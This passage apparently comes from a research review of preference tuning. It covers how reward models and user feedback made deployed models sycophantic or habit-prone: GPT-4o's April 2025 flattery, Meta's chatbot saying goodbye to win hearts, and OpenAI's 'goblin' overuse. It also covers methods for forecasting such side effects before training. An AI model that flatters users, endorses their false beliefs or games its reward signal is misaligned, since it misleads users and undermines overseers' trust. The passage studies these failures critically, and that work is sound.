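Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Every new pair penalises its feature, so this training pushes the reward model away from the feature even when people like it as much as the model does. A developer would first have to measure human preferences to know which biases to correct and by how much. The experiment shows that a few hundred pairs can change a reward model's biases considerably, but it does not establish that the original pairs caused those biases.

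A better reward model does not guarantee a better policy either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred without the penalty, in runs with four random seeds per setting. The reward model still favoured other features that correlate with length, and training reinforced those instead.

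Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. This is because optimisation leads the policy to responses outside that set. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases had the evidence needed to tell the two apart. They recommend optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward and checking several features of the resulting responses, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

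### How biased comparisons make a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which preference tuning increases agreement with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, let A be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal RLHF policy weights the untuned model's responses by exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty (the inverse of β in their paper). It follows that

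agreement after tuning − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the untuned model's responses. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses > average of exp(r/β) over correcting responses.

When β is large, tuning changes the model only slightly, and sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When β is small, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

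In a hypothetical example, the untuned model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Responses that correct the belief all get a reward of 1. Of the responses that agree, 90% get a reward of 0.5, and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, get 3. The reward model therefore gives a higher average reward to correcting the belief (1) than to agreeing with it (0.75).

| β | Average weight, agreeing | Average weight, correcting | Agreement after tuning |
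|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| 1 | 3.49 | 2.72 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 7.39 | 71.3% |

The same preference pairs and reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy in one training run and more than double it in another, so forecasting the outcome requires knowing β as well as the data.

The next step links the reward to the raters. Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic using only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response a and one correcting response c:

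B = average of log[P(a beats c) / P(c beats a)] over mixed pairs.

If the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B is exactly the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. A positive B then means light tuning increases sycophancy. If the labels don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, this conclusion still holds when B is large compared with the error in the fit.

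B can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is excellent. Agreeing responses win 54% of all comparisons. The log odds are 0.41 and −4.60, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Light tuning therefore slightly reduces sycophancy, although someone looking only at the win rate would predict an increase.

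The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

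This supports the theory, but the test is fairly easy, because selecting the highest-scoring response follows the reward model directly and involves no training. The researchers also told the model which side to take when it wrote the 128 responses, whereas the theorem concerns responses written without that instruction. Since the reward favoured correction on most prompts, the overall effect of tuning depends on which prompts the developer uses and how large the gaps are.

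Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the example with β = 0.5, the penalty would be 0.88. In practice, the method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

They conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. A user with a mistaken belief may well prefer an answer that agrees with it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat assistant collect judgments from the user who wrote the prompt.

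### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

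In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. If OpenAI's assessment is right, testing the changes one at a time could not have predicted their combined effect.

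Before the update's release, offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive evaluation and trial results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

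The live trial was poorly suited to detecting this failure. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the new reward signal used the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users by being less honest would do well on both the reward signal and the trial.

The episode is strong evidence that a serious change in behaviour can get past a large developer's tests and reach hundreds of millions of people, but much weaker evidence about what caused the change. OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical update that lacked the user ratings, and has kept the data private. The company described its account as an "early assessment" and said the changes "may have played a part". Each rating also applies to a single response, so the ratings are not strictly preference pairs.

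OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a later addition, in which a candidate model writes new replies to recent user conversations. For 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in the GPT-5 series, the estimated rates typically differed from the actual rates after release by a factor of 1.5. The method requires a trained model, so it can predict behaviour after release but not the effect of a dataset before training.

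### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta ran similar training with a control group, which the GPT-4o case lacks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70B Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward, with the weights for helpfulness and safety held fixed. Users got one version at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

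| Weight of heart reward | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn of a conversation that the user had not ended. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the control. Han and colleagues found the likely cause of the goodbyes in the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, so training the policy to increase its reward led it to produce farewells.

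The versions were designed to differ only in the weight of the heart reward, so the experiment is far stronger evidence that this reward caused the habit than OpenAI's account is for the cause of GPT-4o's behavior. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages could vary with the random seed, but the farewells increased with the weight.

In this case, the developers could predict some effects of the training but missed another. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, so it could be used to forecast the intended effect of a new model quite well. The team had also anticipated that the reward might favour longer or shorter replies, checked for this before training, and kept the average length within 2% of the control. The association with "bye" was just as measurable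 in the data, but finding it in advance would have required searching for unwanted associations without knowing which ones mattered.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" to a reward signal. The word, usually used in metaphors, became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. An investigation after GPT-5.4 found that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

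OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs that mentioned these creatures higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This resembles the OLMo 3 case, where training also changed behaviour in conversations unlike those in the data.

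OpenAI's comparison holds the task constant, which makes the link to the reward credible, but the company did not report confirming the link by retraining a model without the reward. Its account also does not specify whether the reward came from human comparisons or written criteria, so the case is evidence about reward signals in general more than about preference pairs.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the model's supervised fine-tuning data. The company thinks model outputs reused as training data can carry such a habit into later training. If so, a developer who inspects only the current model's reward signals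 could miss a preference that an earlier model's reward introduced.

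## Attempts to forecast the result before training

Developers discovered most of the side effects described above only after training, and some only after release. Several research groups have tried to predict such effects earlier, using the dataset alone, the dataset and the untuned model, or a short trial run. Many of their tests used SFT, so it is often unclear how well the methods would work on preference pairs.

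### Reading the data

The easiest way to forecast the result is to search the data for suspicious words. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on SFT datasets that make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, although the examples seem unrelated to these subjects. The search found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when it rated the examples, even though it was told that data can carry hidden signals and which bias was suspected. Both methods failed partly because people and language models had already removed examples with a visible connection to the subject.

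Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report a fairer test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to create thousands of SFT datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset would produce, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86% of trials, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

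The 86% does not mean that a model could predict most side effects of an ordinary dataset, because the 64 datasets were chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and recognising a behaviour among given options is easier than naming it unprompted. Still, current models can evidently detect patterns in training data that experts miss.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also used a language model to grade preference data, checking whether three public datasets reward agreement with the user. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A forecaster could conclude that these data encourage flattery only slightly and in certain places. That forecast is uncertain, since a similar reading of the OLMo 3 pairs suggested the wrong direction of change.

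### Describing what a dataset rewards

A grader has to know which trait to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a 2024 method, avoids this by having a language model propose principles that could explain the labels and then checking how well they do so. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, replace the proposals with a statistical search in three steps:

1. They convert both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
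2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words. A second model checks the description on other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying for labels. They show which differences between responses the dataset could reward. The third step shows which differences raters did reward. The table gives examples of the estimated changes in win rate, in percentage points.

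| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

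Chatbot Arena users and HH-RLHF raters disagree about refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on conflicting labels. Describing the preferences in a dataset is not enough to predict what a model will learn from them. Movva and colleagues found that raters disliked responses about sustainability, probably because the subject was irrelevant to the prompts. A tuned model might learn to avoid the subject only when it is irrelevant, or it might learn to avoid it even where it matters.

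To test whether the features matter for training, the researchers reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which raters had strongly preferred compliance to refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained with the reversed labels chose it in 46.2%, and its other scores changed little. This shows that the method can find influential pairs, but the researchers did not tune a language model with the corrected data.

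The descriptions are also incomplete. When predicting labels, they improve on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a reward model does. The analysis excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. It would probably have missed the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues saw after RLHF, because lists were equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Earlier training experiments had already found the main dangers it identified, which were that Chatbot Arena data make models less safe and HH-RLHF data make them overconfident.

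### Simulating training inside the untuned model

Wang and colleagues also propose a method that uses the untuned model, called Manipulating Data Features (MDF). It assumes that a dataset's effect on behaviour is already visible in the model's internal states when the model reads the data:

1. The untuned model reads each training example, and the researchers record its internal state at the last token in every layer.
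2. They average these states over the examples, which gives one vector per layer.
3. The model then answers test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while they add α times the vector to its internal states. The number α sets the strength of the simulated training.
4. The share of answers that name the suspected subject is the forecast.

The table compares the forecasts for Qwen3-14B with the results of actual fine-tuning. All figures are percentages of answers that name the subject.

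| Subject | Before tuning | Forecast | After tuning | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 76.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 79.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method reliably captures the direction and magnitude of the change, but the table doesn't support this. Two forecasts are close, one has the right direction but misses most of the increase, and one has the wrong direction. The average error is 40.5 points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change.

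The choice of α also limits what the method can forecast. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which in their detailed safety results means the highest rate, not the one closest to the true rate. Because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the highest rate can never be lower than the starting rate, so the method could not have forecast the fall for New York City. Ordinary data without the hidden bias caused a similar fall, from 75.8% to 0.8%, so most of the fall came from fine-tuning in general. The method forecast no notable change for the ordinary data either.

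The safety tests have the same weakness. Fine-tuning on four harmless-looking or insecure datasets raised the rate of unsafe answers by between 1.1 and 7.1 points, and MDF correctly forecast an increase each time. But it forecast the largest increase, 11.4 points, for a dataset that raised the rate by 4.1, and an increase of only 4.3 points for the dataset that raised it by 7.1.

On Qwen3-14B, MDF takes roughly a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, and four examples were enough to forecast a rise for Reagan. However, every example in that dataset carried the bias, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder to forecast from. They didn't test preference pairs. An adaptation would presumably average the difference between the internal states for chosen and rejected responses, since averaging over both would discard the labels.

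### Measuring a trait in the data

MDF adds to the model's internal states everything the data have in common, including topic and style. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025, each isolate one trait. A persona vector is the average internal state over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that do not. Projecting training responses onto this vector gives a score for the trait before any tuning. The Goodfire probe for harmful compliance works similarly but requires responses from the tuned model, whereas a persona vector requires only the untuned model and a trait named in advance.

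*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses directions of this kind to measure sycophancy in training data. In two of three model families, preference datasets had about the same average score as SFT datasets. Preference tuning also had little or no effect on sycophancy on most benchmarks, because the models had largely acquired it by the end of SFT. This differs from the large increase in OLMo 3, but that increase was in a particular behaviour, giving up a correct answer after an objection. A forecast of sycophancy in general could have been right on these benchmarks and still missed the increase in OLMo 3.

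An average over all the responses in a preference dataset also predicts the result of DPO poorly, because DPO depends on the difference between chosen and rejected responses. Two datasets can be equally sycophantic on average but have opposite effects if one marks the sycophantic responses as chosen and the other marks them as rejected.

For predicting changes on single test questions, the untuned model's probabilities may be more useful than an internal direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studied which answers change when training encourages a model to rely on information in its prompt. Given one question whose answer changed after DPO and one whose answer did not, the gap in log probability between the competing answers before tuning identified the changed one 71.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for an internal direction. Combining the two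 barely improved on the gap alone. The gap is probably predictive because DPO most easily reverses choices that were already close.

### Turning a dataset into a prompt

SALVE, a method that Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, does not require the forecaster to name a trait. It searches for a system prompt that would make the untuned model behave as if it had trained on the dataset. For preference data, it works as follows:

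1. The model's parameters stay fixed. In place of a system prompt, the model gets 256 adjustable vectors, which gradient descent tunes to lower the DPO loss on the data.
2. The researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt. This turns the vectors, which no one can read, into sentences.
3. The answers are often generic or wrong, so the method builds the prompt sentence by sentence. In each round it tries 64 continuations, measures the DPO loss with each candidate as the actual system prompt, and keeps the best four.
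4. The candidate with the lowest loss is the result.

The idea has a theoretical basis for SFT. If a model with a hidden system prompt wrote the responses, that prompt gives them a higher average log probability than any other prompt could, so a perfect search with enough data would find it. For preference pairs, Hu and colleagues prove a similar result only for a version of DPO with graded labels that reflect how strongly the hidden prompt favours one response.

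The first test of SALVE used number sequences from a model that had been told to love a particular animal. The recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also has the model put its vectors into words succeeded 17 times, and seven other ways of optimising a prompt never did.

To test SALVE on preference data, the researchers used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs that would promote sycophancy or misalignment. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. A language model then read each recovered prompt and listed five ways training might have changed behaviour, and another model checked whether the list included the intended trait. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt that usually led to a list including the trait. Prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did, so false positives for these two traits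 were rare.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to an open-ended forecast for preference tuning, but the test conditions were favourable. Each selected dataset had one strong theme, and a developer who didn't know the answer would have to decide which of three prompts to believe. The prompts can also contain invented details, such as a judgmental attitude to carbohydrates in one that correctly pointed to flattery. Hu and colleagues note that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and they leave data whose side effects arose by accident, such as the OLMo 3 pairs, to future work.

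SALVE also does not forecast how strongly a trait will appear, and it sometimes recovers traits that the student does not pick up. Those traits are a useful warning about what a student could learn from the data, but a forecast of a particular training run that included them would be wrong.

### Training a little first

A trial run gives direct evidence of how the model responds to the data. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a trial run of 100 training steps with 14 measurements of the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how unexpected the text is to the model. The trial run provides another ten measurements, such as how quickly and smoothly the loss falls. A set of decision trees learns to predict the final score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from these 24 measurements.

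They trained and tested this predictor on more than 1,300 complete SFT runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 370 runs held out for testing, the root mean square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of forecasts were within three points of the true score. Dataset statistics alone gave an error of 3.50 points and the trial run alone 3.38, so each supplied information the other lacked. Extending a short run's learning curve in a straight line gave an error of 7.43 points.

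These forecasts are accurate partly because the runs differed so much. The published errors and correlations imply that the true scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The researchers varied the size and subject of the datasets and added wrong labels to some of them, and the worst runs damaged the model badly. A developer who completed only the runs forecast to score at least 55% would have saved 58% of the computing cost and kept 94.5% of the runs that actually reached that score.

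Choosing between reasonable preference datasets requires finer distinctions. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, Llama models tuned on five public datasets had average scores within four points of each other, and datasets next to each other in the ranking differed by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Even if TuneAhead were equally accurate on these datasets, the predicted difference between two of them would typically be off by about 2.1 points, assuming the forecast errors were independent.

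A predictor for a new model also needs its own training data. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs on Qwen2-0.5B. A developer must therefore complete hundreds of training runs to build the predictor, which is worthwhile only if they plan many more. TuneAhead also forecasts benchmark scores, not unexpected behaviours, and its training data contain no preference pairs.

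*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict behaviour from other models' results instead of a trial run. The task is to predict whether fine-tuning will cause a given kind of misalignment when both the model and the dataset are new to the forecaster. This is a demanding test, and it resembles the situation of a developer about to train a stronger model. One baseline checks whether the same data caused the problem in most of 12 other models. A similar majority vote would have picked the best of the five preference datasets that Djuhera and colleagues compared.

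### How much a longer trial can help

Three of TuneAhead's creators have also studied the limits of trial runs. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the squared error of the best possible forecast after c training steps into two parts:

error(c) = E[Var(R | full run)] + E[Var(R | first c steps) − Var(R | full run)].

The variance of the final score R, given what the forecaster has seen so far, has two parts. The first would remain even if the forecaster had watched the whole run, for example because the evaluation is noisy. The second shrinks as the trial gets longer. If the variance is 9 and noise in the evaluation accounts for 1, a longer trial can remove at most 8.

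Under certain assumptions about the late stages of training, they prove that the second part shrinks no faster than K × c^(−α), where K and α depend on the task. If the error follows this curve, halving the second part takes twice as many steps when α is 1 and four times as many when α is 0.5. In experiments with 1,500 repeated runs for each task and trial length, the uncertainty fell quickly for sentiment classification and slowly for arithmetic. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, a longer trial made little difference.

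The framework helps a developer decide when to stop a trial, but it covers only part of the forecasting problem. Its ideal forecaster already knows the average result of training this model on this dataset, so the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness, such as the order of the examples. A developer with a new dataset needs to predict that average. For DPO, this may be most of the difficulty, since two studies with narrow measures found little variation between repeated runs. Preference tuning is also not among the tasks discussed for the framework.

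### Forecasts and explanations

A predictor deserves more credit if researchers fixed it before seeing the results, because it could then have failed. The table shows whether the methods above and four earlier predictors from the literature on preference data meet this standard.

| Predictor | Tested on preference tuning | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of chosen and rejected responses (CHES) | Yes | Ranked sets of pairs by how far the chosen responses would lose probability |
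| Logit-linear selection | Yes | Selected pairs that produced a chosen trait |
| SALVE | Yes | Usually identified a trait that researchers had selected for |
| Probabilities before tuning | Yes | Gave moderately accurate forecasts of which answers would change |
| Teachers' log ratio of sycophancy | Yes | Fitted the results afterwards |
| Gap in quality between responses | Yes | Fitted the results afterwards |
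| Verbal descriptions | Reward models only | Located pairs that affected safety |
| MDF | No | Two close forecasts out of four on Qwen3-14B |
| TuneAhead | No | Forecast benchmark scores accurately |

The first four tests in the table succeeded, so some results of preference tuning can be predicted. But the CHES score does not predict what the model will write instead of the chosen responses, and logit-linear selection and SALVE worked on data that researchers had selected for a trait. No test in the table shows a predictor identifying an accidental side effect of an ordinary preference dataset before anyone had seen it.

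The two predictors fitted after training may also prove useful. Blank and colleagues took the form of the log ratio from theory, which makes a coincidence less likely, but they estimated its slope from the same students whose behaviour it explains. A proper forecast would use that slope to predict the result for new teachers. Similarly, Geng and colleagues used the results from all 21 of their datasets to find the point where a wider gap in quality stops helping.

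Hindsight helps even more in explaining a known effect, such as the farewells of Meta's chatbot. An explanation shows that the warning sign was in the data, but not that someone searching the data before training would have distinguished it from harmless associations.

### Why forecasts fail

Training is a computation, so anyone with the same data, model, settings and random seed can in principle find the result by running it. A forecast is useful only if it takes less computation than the training. Some obstacles make certain kinds of forecast impossible, while others only increase the computation needed.

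Nobody knows the true reward behind the labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify the response with the highest average reward, so a forecaster with only these comparisons cannot always tell whether training will make users better off. Collecting other data, such as how strongly people prefer one response to another, would reduce this problem. Even without such data, the forecaster may be able to predict what the model will do, because training uses the labels and not the true reward.

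The result depends on both the data and the model, so no forecast from the dataset alone can always be right. For example, tuning on the code-only pairs made Llama, but not Qwen, much worse at science questions. A forecaster who saw only the pairs would have to give the same number for both models, and even the best compromise would be off by about five points for each. A forecaster who also has the untuned model can in principle avoid this problem, but using the model well is difficult and can take a lot of compute.

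A person reading preference pairs one at a time will miss a signal that is spread over many of them, but the signal can be easy to measure in total. Suppose that 125,000 pairs lean towards a trait by 0.008 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is then nearly 300 times its standard error, so a forecaster who knew the right direction would almost certainly detect it. Finding the direction is harder, because an obvious description of the trait can fail to capture the behaviour that a model learns from the pairs, as Blank and colleagues found.

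Effects also interact, as OpenAI believes they did in the GPT-4o update, so adding up the results of separate trials does not always predict the combined result. A developer can always test the exact mixture they plan to use, but testing every possible mixture would take many trials. Ten data sources allow 1,023 combinations, even if their proportions and the training settings stay fixed. Modeling the interactions could reduce the number of trials needed, and *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites recent attempts to do so.

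The most persistent obstacle is that a forecaster must know which behaviour to ask about. MDF needs a suspected subject, a persona vector needs a trait, and TuneAhead needs a benchmark. Possible behaviours are unlimited, so no list can cover them all. Even complete training does not remove this obstacle, because tests of the finished model also cover only the behaviours that somebody chose to measure. SALVE, verbal descriptions and language models that list possible side effects can suggest behaviours that nobody had thought of, but someone must then measure each one in a tuned model to find out which are real.

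## What this means for testing an alignment method before release

Tests of preference tuning can support a claim about one trained model or a claim about the tuning method. A developer can support a claim about one model, such as "This model rarely gives up a correct answer", by testing that model thoroughly, even if another dataset would have produced a worse one. A claim about the method, such as "This algorithm aligns models better than DPO", covers datasets, starting models and random seeds that nobody has tried yet. To support it, the developer has to train many models and vary everything that a later user might change.

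Evidence about a model cannot replace evidence about the algorithm that trained it, or vice versa. A model may score well because of its data rather than the algorithm, and an algorithm that usually works well can still produce a bad model from an unsuitable dataset. Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that papers proposing new algorithms use different base models, datasets and tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

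### Whether the ranking of algorithms holds

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with RLHF using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that better data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved mathematics by up to 2.5% and general performance by up to 1.2%. As Li notes, the study covered only two or three algorithms.

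Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) found in *The Paradox of Preference* that which of two algorithms did better depended on the amount of training data. They tuned the same 7B model with DPO and with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses in each pair instead of an ever wider one. The table gives scores after training on human labels, measured on MT Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

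| Share of the data | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.72 | 5.48 |
| 75% | 6.54 | 6.30 |
| 50% | 6.90 | 6.69 |
| 25% | 6.82 | 6.93 |

IPO's large deficit on the full data came mostly from its settings. With β tuned for both methods, DPO scored 7.18 and IPO 7.11.

Another of their results casts doubt on the smaller differences in the table. When they reversed 75% of the labels in a version of the data that GPT-4 Turbo had judged, DPO scored 6.98, compared with 6.99 with the original labels. Devanathan and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't depend on the quality of the data. It's more likely that MT Bench scores reflect severe damage but not whether this model had learned the right preferences. If so, they also can't be used to rank two algorithms that differ by a tenth of a point.

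*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight algorithms on several tasks. Four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) use pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) use pointwise losses, which push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. The main comparisons use each algorithm's best result across at least six values of β and four learning rates.

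| Model and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | Seven algorithms won 90–93% of comparisons, ASFT 87% |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | No clear order |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Every pairwise algorithm beat every pointwise one |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Every pairwise algorithm beat every pointwise one |
| Qwen 7B and 14B, mathematics | Pairwise algorithms did as well or better |

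The advantage of pairwise losses therefore held for two model families at 7–8B. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four algorithms from eight picks the top four, so the clean separation is unlikely to be chance. But the best pairwise algorithm differed between the models. ORPO did best overall on Llama 8B, while on Mistral, IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO led on Arena-Hard. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the dataset from that of model size, because it used only the 3B model for the summary task.

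Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt, including pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The two types of loss differ only on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither type performs well on very hard ones. This would explain why the 3B results show no clear order.

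Settings mattered more than most choices of algorithm. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β parameter. Adding and tuning one raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0, while the best and worst tuned algorithms differed by 5.4 points.

Li kept the data source fixed and varied the model size. Qwen 2.5 models were trained on responses to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on its held-out problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

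| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last to first, and Li concludes that the ranking reverses with scale. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the table, because the main scores count only answers in the required format. Extracting answers more leniently lowers SimPO's 7B score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The lenient method probably misses some of SimPO's correct answers, so the true lead may lie in between. Li also trained the 7B models with a small add-on instead of updating all their parameters, and did not repeat those runs after fixing a bug in how random seeds were handled.

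Li also trained 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5B model, each with five seeds, and none was significantly better than the original. The versions may still differ in quality. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but five seeds were too few for that difference to meet the stricter significance threshold needed when comparing so many versions. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. With 5,000 problems, a score near 27% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so their order is probably noise.

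The choice of algorithm can therefore matter, but the best algorithm for one model, amount of data or test is often not the best for another. In OLMo 3, swapping the two teachers affected sycophantic agreement far more than changing the algorithm did.

### A test plan

A developer who wants to claim that a new method is better than an existing one could test it as follows.

1. Tune the settings of both methods with the same budget, and include a run with reversed labels. Without equal tuning, the comparison may measure how well the default settings happen to suit each method. If reversing the labels doesn't change the scores, the tests can't detect what the developer wants to measure.
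2. Train both methods on several datasets from different sources. A gain on one dataset may depend on its prompts, its responses or its size.
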